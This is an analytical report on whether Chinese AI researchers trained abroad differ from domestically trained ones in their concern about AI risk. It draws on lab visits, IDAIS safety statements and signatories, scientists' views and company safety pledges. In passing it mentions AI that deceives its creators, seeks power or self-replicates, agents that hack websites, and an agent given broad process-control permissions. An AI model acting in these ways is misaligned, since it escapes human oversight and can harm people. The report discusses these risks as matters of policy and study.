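More is known about the career of Zhang Chi. Che interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, about a month after he had moved from ByteDance to Peking University. Zhang earned his bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University and became interested in AI through an online course by Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist. He then did a doctorate at UCLA, interned at Google, and returned to Beijing in 2021 to work at a research institute founded by his supervisor, Zhu Songchun. He joined ByteDance in early 2025.

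Che asked how many of ByteDance's leaders believed that ever larger language models would lead to AGI, but he didn't ask about safety. Zhang answered for himself. He doubts that feeding more data to larger models will be enough, though he expects the results to be very useful. He says he more or less agrees with Zhu, who is well known for the same doubt.

In this case, training abroad may have made a researcher less worried about the current generation of AI. A doctoral student who spends years in Los Angeles with a leading critic of scaling will hear good reasons to think that language models won't become superintelligent. With a different supervisor elsewhere in California, the same student might have heard the opposite. So even if foreign supervisors strongly influence what their students think about AI, the average effect on returnees could be close to zero.

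Zhang's doubts about language models don't mean he thinks AI is safe. Someone can expect scaling to fail and another method to succeed, and still fear the result. The institute where he worked after UCLA has "general artificial intelligence" in its name, so Zhu evidently thinks the goal is worth pursuing.

Zhang talked about OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in China in 2026. The only danger he mentioned was to privacy, as he was uncomfortable giving it all his personal information. One of his students had let it supervise the training of a model. It checked on the program, killed the process if something went wrong, looked for the bug and started again, so the group could go to sleep. Zhang called this "a magic moment" and raised no concern about what else the agent had permission to do, which a safety researcher might have asked about.

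The interview also gives a reason for silence that has little to do with education. Zhang described ByteDance as fairly relaxed, with a two-hour break at noon, but said that leaders cared most about the benchmarks they were responsible for. If your model did badly on a benchmark, it would count against you at your next performance evaluation. Under these rules, an engineer gets no credit for spending a month on loss of control unless a manager has made that a target, and returnees with strong opinions about AI risk are evaluated the same way as everyone else.

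Another returnee's foreign experience was much less relevant. A member of Ant Group's Ling team told Lambert about working for eleven years as a software engineer in the United States, at Microsoft and the payments company Square, and returning to China during the pandemic to be near family. Most of that work probably had no connection to AI risk. Zhang returned to follow his supervisor and this engineer returned for family, so how much they feared AI doesn't seem to have affected either decision.

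### Why so few talked about risk

Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to "extreme humility". On 7 May he revised his essay to attribute it instead to their upbringing and education, writing that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Wang thought his observation was accurate but called explaining it by temperament culturally essentialist. Her objection applies more to the first version of his essay than to the second.

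Her own explanation was an unspoken social contract that leaves the hardest questions about AI, such as its effects on jobs and equality, to the state and the academic institutions it funds. Xu said that a worried engineer in a democracy can lobby lawmakers or start a public argument, but an ordinary researcher in China can do neither and so has little reason to spend time on the problem. The Moonshot staff blamed a shortage of computing power. Wang also suspected caution, because a researcher facing a group of Westerners who may write everything down will choose the safest thing to say.

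These explanations have different implications for returnees, and they can be told apart by looking at different comparisons.

| Explanation | Returnees and colleagues in the same lab | Where else a difference should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling discourages debate | Returnees talk more, if university matters as well as childhood | Between people who left China at different ages |
| The state handles such questions | Little difference while both work in China | Between Chinese researchers in Beijing and in California |
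| Computing power is scarce | No difference | Between labs with many chips and labs with few |
| Guests make people cautious | Returnees could be more relaxed or more careful | Between formal meetings and private conversations |

The tour comes closest to testing the explanation about computing power. China Chatbot describes the same habit of putting off problems at every lab the group visited, including those with plenty of chips. Xu adds that some labs use three fifths of their computing power for research, and others about half. So the labs have computing power for experiments but choose to use it on other subjects. Scarcity makes that choice easier to understand, but it can't explain why people lack opinions about superintelligence, because forming an opinion doesn't require computing power.

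The evidence that researchers leave the subject to the state is mixed. If they do, we would expect professors and state-backed scientists to speak more freely about it than company staff, and some do. China Chatbot contrasts the technicians with Andrew Yao and Gao Wen, who have spoken publicly about AGI, and raises the question of how well such people represent the companies. But Yao and Gao are also much older and more eminent than an intern at Moonshot, and that alone could explain the contrast.

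Some company researchers do speak up about who should control AI, as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek has. The developers trying to stop their agents from hacking websites hadn't waited for the regulator. Perhaps researchers deal with whatever breaks their own products and leave the wider effects on society to officials. That division of work would be sensible for most technologies, but it works poorly for loss of control, because the danger to society would begin as a fault in a product.

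Some people seemed cautious about what they told the visitors. A respected Chinese policy expert said that safety researchers were concerned about ordinary individuals being able to advance frontier models. The China Media Project's researcher then asked whether the expert was worried about open-source AI. The expert paused briefly, said no, and made a remark about helping developing countries that resembled the government's position. The lab employee who replied to Lambert also thought that he had missed the rivalry between Chinese labs because people didn't want to show it to a visitor.

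Caution doesn't fully explain these answers, though. Staff who wanted to be careful in front of Western guests could have said that they took safety very seriously, as companies everywhere do. Calling the research overrated was riskier, so it was probably honest. The common reply that AGI is AI that can do the speaker's own job may also be sincere, since many Americans define it in much the same way.

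Only Lambert's explanation clearly predicts a difference between returnees and their colleagues, and the visitors could easily have tested it by asking everyone where they had studied. H fits the prediction fairly well. He studied in California, and he complains that the Chinese AI scene suffers from "metaphysical poverty" and rarely asks what the technology fundamentally is. But he also finds Silicon Valley too full of philosophers, and he may have liked such questions before he left home. Zhang, who trained abroad for longer, spoke frankly about ByteDance's weaknesses but never brought up long-term risk. Both went to school in China, where, if Lambert is right, people learn early to stay silent.

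Fluency in English could also create a false difference. An intern may explain a training method easily in English but struggle to say what she thinks about human extinction, because she has never needed to discuss it in English. A returnee with the same opinions would sound more thoughtful. Lambert told a reader that about 30% of the visiting group spoke Mandarin, so the visitors didn't depend entirely on English. Wang, who grew up in China, came away with the same impression as Lambert, so language probably wasn't the main problem.

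The comparison with America may be unfair for another reason. The travellers compared Chinese interns in their mid-twenties with Western researchers they knew or had heard of, and Xu was thinking of people who discuss AI risk on podcasts or lobby politicians. Those people are usually older and have chosen to speak publicly. Young researchers in San Francisco with a model to train and a deadline may also have little to say about humanity's future. The visitors had no matching group of American students to compare, since, according to Lambert, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships.

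## International dialogues and signed statements: which Chinese scientists take part

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who appears to have trained in China, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, who spent thirty years at American universities, has given equally serious warnings. A foreign education therefore doesn't seem necessary for this concern, though it may help a scientist get invited to the meetings where people sign statements about it. Very few of the people who build Chinese models have signed these statements, so the statements are poor evidence of what those people think.

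### How the dialogues work

Yao and Yoshua Bengio convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, they met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

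IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the meetings, hosts and signatories but gives no criteria for choosing guests. Personal contacts probably matter a good deal. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting in Shanghai. Two other signatories of that year's statement, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, work at both Qi Zhi and the Tsinghua institute that Yao also runs.

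The participants discuss the risks, agree on a joint statement and usually take it to policymakers or company executives. In Venice, the scientists based the statement on the first day's discussions and presented it to policymakers on the second. In Beijing and Shanghai, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

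| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced AI, and research on how to verify safety claims |
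| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests and monitoring before and after release, verifiable red lines, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Protection against cyber and biological attacks that use AI, with tests before release and delays where necessary |

A signature can mean quite different things on different statements. The Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The London text, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, is mostly about criminals and terrorists. Its signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control only as a risk further ahead. Someone could sign it without taking seriously the idea that AI might escape human control.

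The London demands would also burden Chinese companies. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release. They considered delays especially important for models with openly released weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Many of China's best-known models have open weights. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, which is harder to dismiss as empty diplomacy than signing a general call for cooperation.

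A signature on a joint text is weaker evidence of someone's views than an article they wrote alone, because a participant may accept a sentence about extinction in exchange for one about international cooperation. Participants who disagree can decline to sign, and outsiders don't learn their reasons.

### Who has signed

The count below covers the first four statements and includes everyone whose listed job is at an institution in mainland China, whatever their nationality. It leaves out Chinese scientists who work abroad, such as Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed three of the four. Many signatories have more than one job, so anyone with a company post counts under companies, and anyone else with a university post counts under universities. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, counts under universities because she leads a centre at Tsinghua, although IDAIS lists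 her without an employer.

| Employer | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 (40%) |
| State-backed institutes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 (32%) |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 (24%) |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 25 |

The "other" is Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The table stops at Shanghai because Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only two Chinese signatories for London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

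Six of the 25 signatories supplied 19 of the 43 signatures. Yao signed all four statements, and Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed three each. Zhang Ya-Qin also attended the Venice meeting, but his name is missing from the list printed under its statement, so his total may be one too low. Fourteen people signed only once.

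Company staff signed mostly when the meeting was in China. They supplied six of the 28 signatures at the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, but only one of the 15 at those in Oxford and Venice. Time may be part of the reason, since a company founder can attend a two-day meeting across town more easily than spend a week in Italy. The choice of city therefore affects who appears to care about AI safety.

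The lists give job titles but not degrees, so they don't show what share of the signatories are returnees. Knowing the share would be of limited help. Suppose 15 of the 25 (60%) had studied or worked abroad for more than a year. Even if the 25 were a random sample of senior Chinese AI scientists who worry about extreme risk, the true share of returnees among such scientists could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. To learn whether returnees were more likely to worry, we would also need to know their share among senior Chinese AI scientists in general. If that share was also 60%, the sample would show no difference between the two groups.

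The 25 are not a random sample, because the organisers, who are Western and Chinese scientists with international careers, invite people they know or have heard of. Many of the meetings' best-known guests speak English well and hold high rank, and both traits are probably more common among older returnees.

The lists of signatories leave out some scientists who speak about AI safety in Chinese. Logogram picked Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they were among the scientists most vocal on safety but had received less Western coverage than some others. Of the three, only Huang signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, and he signed only the Beijing one. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is not on the list. Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, is also absent from all four lists. Concordia AI's *Special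 Edition* on that year's World AI Conference reports that he warned there about losing control of self-improving AI systems.

### The same names on other statements

In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and industry figures joined Western scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies Zeng Yi as one of the signatories. Two months earlier, Zeng had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He and Yao later signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which concerns AI that could help people design or build biological weapons.

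Tang Jie, founder of the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was among the initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on things AI must never do. The call's *Individual Signatories* list includes at least four more people from Chinese institutions in that first group: Huang Tiejun, Brian Tse, and Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua. Tang, Huang and Tse had already signed an IDAIS statement, so the call adds only two people to the 25. Adding up signatures across statements would therefore exaggerate how many Chinese scientists are involved.

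The Western signatories on the Red Lines list include more than two dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of them ordinary engineers or researchers, whereas the only initial signatory from a Chinese company that builds large models is Tang, its founder. Nobody on the list resembles the interns in their mid-twenties who do much of the work in Chinese labs.

One explanation is that young Chinese researchers worry less. Another is that the organisers found Western signatories through friends in San Francisco and London, and knew few people in Beijing's Haidian district. Signing a foreign petition on a political subject would also be riskier for a junior engineer in Beijing than for a famous professor. The list isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Counting signatures is a bad way to compare returnees with domestically trained researchers inside a lab, because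 almost nobody in either group signs.

### Which senior scientists trained abroad

Prominent scientists' arguments are more informative than their signatures because the arguments go back further and several were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences. The table shows how seven of these scientists fit the definitions of returnee and domestically trained researcher.

| Scientist | Time abroad | IDAIS statements signed |
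|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Thirty years at American universities | 5 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Almost certainly many years | 4 or 5 |
| Xue Lan | Probably an American doctorate | At least 3 |
| Zhou Bowen | Over a decade at IBM in the United States | None of the first four |
| Zeng Yi | Appears to have trained in China | At least 3 |
| Huang Tiejun | Appears to have trained in China | At least 1 |
| Zhang Bo | Two years at the University of Illinois | None of the first four |

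Yao and Zhou are clearly returnees, and Zhang Ya-Qin almost certainly is too. Tsinghua AIR describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for scientists who are not Chinese citizens, which suggests a long period abroad. Zhang Bo is harder to classify. He spent time in Illinois, but too long ago to have learned today's arguments about frontier AI there.

The entries for Xue, Zeng and Huang are provisional. Singer and colleagues profile Xue and Zeng, and Logogram profiles Huang, but the profiles describe their work, not where they earned their doctorates. This matters most for Zeng and Huang, whose cases test whether a Chinese scientist can come to fear extreme AI risk without studying abroad. If one of them had a foreign doctorate, the test would depend on the other alone.

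### What the returnees argue

Yao is the most alarmed of the four returnees. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to coordinate on superintelligence and collected these quotations to show that China is willing to do so. The quotations are real, but the memo is unlikely to include Chinese scientists who think the danger is exaggerated.

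Zhang Ya-Qin, who used to run a large technology company, helped found IDAIS and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. At the Oxford meeting, he called on governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering".

Xue Lan studies public policy and mostly talks about institutions, but he also co-wrote the paper with Yao, Bengio and Hinton that warned of an irreversible loss of control. Before that, in 2021, he chaired an advisory body to China's Ministry of Science and Technology when it published ethical norms for AI, which included keeping AI under human control at all times. He also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper that described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford signatories had used the same phrase nine months earlier, and it became the main theme in Venice two months after the paper.

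Zhou Bowen is more interested in engineering. His 45-degree line, the idea that safety should advance as fast as capability, comes with a "causal ladder" of safety techniques. On the lowest rung, developers fine-tune a model so that it roughly follows human values. Higher up, they can intervene in how it works, and at the top the model reflects on its own actions and corrects them. Logogram finds some of the arrangement odd. For example, the ladder puts two fairly similar kinds of training on different rungs and includes "scalable oversight", which is more a goal than a working technique.

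Zhou now says developers should build safety into AI from the start rather than add it afterwards. But SafeWork-R1, the main model from this line of research, doesn't obviously differ from models trained in the usual way. His engagement still goes well beyond speeches, because his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

### What the others argue

Zeng Yi's warnings are about as stark as Yao's. He told the Security Council that humans had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and might need decades to do so. In a 2024 interview he said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety problems.

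Huang Tiejun took up the subject earlier than most, publishing an article in 2015 on the "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one. He wrote that it might overtake us because computer hardware is better than human tissue and because machines can work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves repeatedly. These are standard premises in the Western argument for AI risk, but Huang drew a hopeful conclusion from them. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, though he admitted that we might meet either angels or devils.

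By 2021 Huang was writing about how to control AGI, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. In 2025, asked whether developing capability and safety contradicted each other, he replied that nobody should blunt a spear because it was too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields. That reply is in some tension with calling for a pause, though he gave no sign of having changed his mind about it. BAAI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

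Zhang Bo's concern about AI began with the weaknesses of existing systems. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines were nearly as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control and explain. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, a risk the London signatories now treat as urgent, and worried more about deepfake fraud. He has also warned that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

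### Whether background explains the difference

These seven scientists' views don't divide in any obvious way by whether they trained abroad. Yao and Zeng both talk about extinction. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin emphasise governance and investment, Zhou and Zhang Bo technical methods, and Huang has supported both a pause and faster work on defences. Their jobs explain these differences better than their education does, since a professor of public policy tends to talk about institutions and the head of a laboratory about what it makes.

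If anything, the clearest support for slowing down comes from the domestically trained scientists. Zeng and Huang, the two who appear to have trained in China, both signed the pause letter. This is weak evidence, because whether a scientist signs a particular letter can depend on who happened to send it to them.

The dates also suggest that study abroad was not the main source of these scientists' concern about AI. Huang's superbrain article appeared about five years before Yao's first known public remarks on AI risk. Zhou says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety only more recently. None of the seven seems to have returned from study abroad with a worked-out fear of AI.

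Two domestically trained scientists who fear extreme risk show that such fear doesn't require a foreign education, but a foreign education could still make it more likely. Suppose 5% of senior returnees and 1% of senior domestically trained scientists were seriously worried about extinction. With a thousand people in each group, fifty returnees and ten domestically trained scientists would be worried. Journalists and conference organisers could easily find several of each, so the two groups would look alike from outside even though returnees were five times as likely to worry.

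Scientists who trained in China may also have picked up their concern about AI safety from foreigners later in their careers. Zeng sat on a UN advisory body on AI, contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and attended the first IDAIS meeting in Oxford. Friendly arguments with Bengio and Russell might have influenced him more than a foreign doctorate in robotics would have. If so, international contact still matters, but researchers get it once they are senior, and a lab's hiring records would not show it.

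This explanation works less well for Huang, who was writing about superintelligence in Chinese eight years before IDAIS began. He could have read foreign books by then, and he certainly had by 2021. Logogram suggests that some Chinese experts may comment on AI safety to be seen as part of a global group of farsighted scientists, and finds this more likely when their interest is recent and thin. Huang's interest is long-standing, though his writing is sometimes muddled.

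Logogram doubts that the statements are mainly a show for foreigners, because most of them come from Chinese speeches and articles that nobody promoted in English. But the Chinese audience could include officials, and a scientist who calls for keeping AI under human control is now repeating something Xi Jinping has said. Statements made before July 2026 are therefore better evidence of a scientist's own views than later ones.

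### How the circle got its own association

Several of these scientists later built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. In their account, concern about catastrophic risk began among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. This concern gained standing in 2023, when Chinese experts signed the Center for AI Safety and Oxford statements and China joined the summit at Bletchley Park.

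Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at Bletchley, which gave the Chinese scientists a model to copy. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, joined a panel at BAAI's annual conference. Several Chinese panelists responded to his comments by expressing enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not make clear which risks it meant.

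Months of competition followed. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese one. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The association finally launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, hosted by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, the month Singer and colleagues published their study.)

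The association's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues profile Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as its most notable builders. Each of the four signed at least three IDAIS statements. Fu is not on the association's website, but she published an article about its launch.

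This history is fairly good evidence that foreign contact helped bring safety ideas into Chinese institutions. The contact took place among prominent people at summits, panels and dialogues, and didn't depend on many young returnees bringing the ideas into labs. Zeng seems to have been as useful in this contact as Yao.

The association has less influence over labs than its name suggests. Unlike the original British and American institutes, it doesn't appear to test frontier models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly because China wants a place in international discussions. They also suggest it may have influenced a speech by Xi, so its members could eventually affect companies through regulation. Companies that treat safety as a matter of compliance would then have to respond, regardless of what their researchers thought or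 where they had studied.

### Two Chinese scholars on Capitol Hill

Xue and Zeng appeared at a public meeting on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington at the end of April 2026. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined them. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) dates the event to 30 April, while MIRI cites a video dated 29 April, possibly because of the time difference with Beijing.

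All four speakers said that losing control of advanced AI was plausible, that current assessments might underestimate the risk, and that governments were not doing enough. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping a superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue argued that the real competition was over who could build the most capable and safest systems, rather than between countries. He proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and monitoring.

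Xue also defended China's approach to regulation. He described it as learning by doing, in which officials cooperate with industry and tighten the rules as the technology develops. MIRI quotes his remark that existing international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, but he was not criticizing Beijing's own approach.

The event allows a small comparison between a probable returnee and a scientist who appears to have trained in China. They agreed about the danger, and each spoke about the part of it he studies. A senator who wanted to hear about existential risk had invited both to speak to an American audience, so a Chinese scientist who considered the subject overblown would probably not have been invited. The fullest account comes from Xue's own institute and gives him the most space.

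### Whether the scientists speak for the companies

The writers who visited Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 met few people who talked like Yao or Zeng, and one writer questioned how well such figures represent the companies. The signatures suggest that, with one exception, such figures represent the companies poorly.

Six of the 25 IDAIS signatories had posts at companies. Two were Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, and Tian Suning, an investor. The other four were from companies that build large general-purpose models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Z.ai, Li Hang of ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. Each of these four signed once. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax signed any of the first four statements.

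Z.ai is the exception. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and Tang, then its chief scientist, signed in Venice and later joined the Red Lines call. In October 2025 Zhang also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and the following month its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight AI companies. Z.ai was the only one of the eight whose chief executive had signed. It found six signatories among current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none among those companies' leaders. It found no signatories from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI.

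Z.ai's boss signed in public, whereas the bosses of worried employees at the American companies stayed silent. His signature may reflect his own views or the image he wants for the company, but it isn't evidence of what his engineers believe. It also doesn't commit Z.ai to anything, since the statement had no means of enforcement and the company went on building more capable models.

Senior academics can still reach companies by other routes. The scientists met company executives after the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai. Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, the Yao Class, supplies founders and researchers to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Its students can hear a Turing Award winner warn about human extinction without going abroad. Nobody seems to have asked the programme's graduates whether he persuaded them, and answers from those who joined commercial labs would be especially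 useful.

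## Lab comparisons: whether leadership and hiring mix go with safety practice

Across eight Chinese AI developers, a leader's foreign training is a poor predictor of how much the lab does to prevent severe harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director returned from abroad, has published a detailed plan for managing such risks. But Z.ai, whose leaders appear to have trained in China, withheld the weights of a powerful model for safety reasons. Staff at Moonshot, whose founder returned from America, told visitors that safety research was overrated.

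### Who leads the labs and whom they hire

| Developer | Leader and training | Known hiring preference | Safety work on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: China | Graduates of Chinese universities | Signed the 2024 industry pledge but not its 2025 renewal |
| Z.ai | Tang Jie and Zhang Peng: apparently China | Unclear | Signed the 2024 pledge; delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 |
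| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: apparently China | Unclear | Signed the 2024 pledge |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No founder in a comparable role | Unclear | Signed the 2024 pledge; discloses some misaligned behaviour |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: China, then the United States | Unclear | Curbs on cyber offence in its Kimi models |
| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui: China, then the United States | New doctorates and interns from around the world | Separate alignment and preparedness department |
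| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, a recent arrival from OpenAI | Experienced staff from ByteDance's data teams | Little |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen: over a decade at IBM in the United States | Unclear | Risk framework, with tests of more than 20 models |

Wu Yonghui has had more recent contact with an American frontier lab than most Chinese lab leaders. *加速AI布局！傳字節跳動延攬谷歌高級副總吳永輝加盟 親自操刀大模型開發* (陳, 2025) reports that he joined Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, in February 2025 after 17 years at Google, where he was a core contributor to the Gemini 1.5 model. *ByteDance Seed*, an entry in the online directory Lab Index, lists a first degree from Nanjing University and a 2008 doctorate from the University of California, Riverside. Online directories make mistakes, but the doctorate date is consistent with his 17 years at Google.

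Wu's job has grown since he arrived. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) describes his position as similar to chief scientist, with Zhu Wenjia still leading Seed. In October 2026, Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* called Wu the head of Seed.

His doctorate predates today's arguments about large models, but he almost certainly heard them at Google DeepMind, where he worked until 2025. It is unclear what he thought of them. The same is true of Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent. A lab that recruits from an American competitor usually wants to learn how that competitor trains its models, and may not ask for the recruit's views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

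Tsinghua alumni founded both Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI in *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot was at an American institution in 2019, whereas Tang Jie of Z.ai seems to have made his career mainly at Tsinghua. Tang and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, have signed international statements on extreme risk. Yang did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements.

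Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the leader most often described as a believer in AGI. But "AGI" may mean something modest at these companies. At Shanghai's WAIC conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects AI of that kind has less reason to fear losing control than someone who expects a superintelligence, so belief in AGI is a weak sign of worry about it.

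Zhou Bowen has said much more about risk than the company leaders. He also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI reported that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

Less is known about hiring, since DeepSeek is the only lab whose contributors anyone has publicly counted. ByteDance recruits new PhD graduates and research interns globally through ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program*. It was also advertising nearly 100 AI jobs in the United States in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026). A Chinese engineer who takes one of those jobs and stays in the United States isn't a returnee, but can share the same ideas with colleagues in Beijing that a returnee could.

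Researchers also move between the labs. Daya Guo, one of DeepSeek's best-known authors, joined ByteDance in April 2026, according to Lab Index. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* (2026) reports that Tencent has offered some people on ByteDance's data teams up to three times their pay. If this goes on, the labs' hiring mixes will become more alike, and a count from 2025 will become a less accurate guide to who works where.

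A lab's reputation for international hiring is a poor guide to who does its safety work, as one ByteDance researcher shows. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* page lists Wanjun Zhong as working on "super alignment", which usually means keeping AI systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. She took a joint doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia. Unless the short profile leaves out a job abroad, she is a domestically trained researcher working on a central problem in frontier safety.

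### What the companies have promised

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 goes well beyond content safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models with methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also agreed to strengthen data security, allow outside oversight, and do research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots. China's AI Industry Alliance organised the pledge. The alliance works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

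The pledge has no binding enforcement, but CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It also pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. Compliance staff at the signatories would therefore have had a work reason to read two of the main American safety policies, even if they had never left China.

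Three Chinese firms have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. These put more emphasis on defining the thresholds at which a risk becomes too serious to accept. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Concordia AI reported that 13 companies joined a later Chinese pledge on agent safety.

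Signatures don't distinguish the labs' safety practices very well. DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all signed in 2024, but their safety work since then has been quite different. DeepSeek did not sign the renewal in 2025, which might mean that it had lost interest, or that a small company with a famous model wanted to avoid more paperwork.

### What they have done

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a process for monitoring and managing severe risks. A companion report covers tests of more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk. The two documents are the best evidence of frontier safety work at any of the eight labs, but Shanghai AI Laboratory is also the least like the others because it is state-backed, evaluates other developers' models, and doesn't depend on a popular chatbot for its income.

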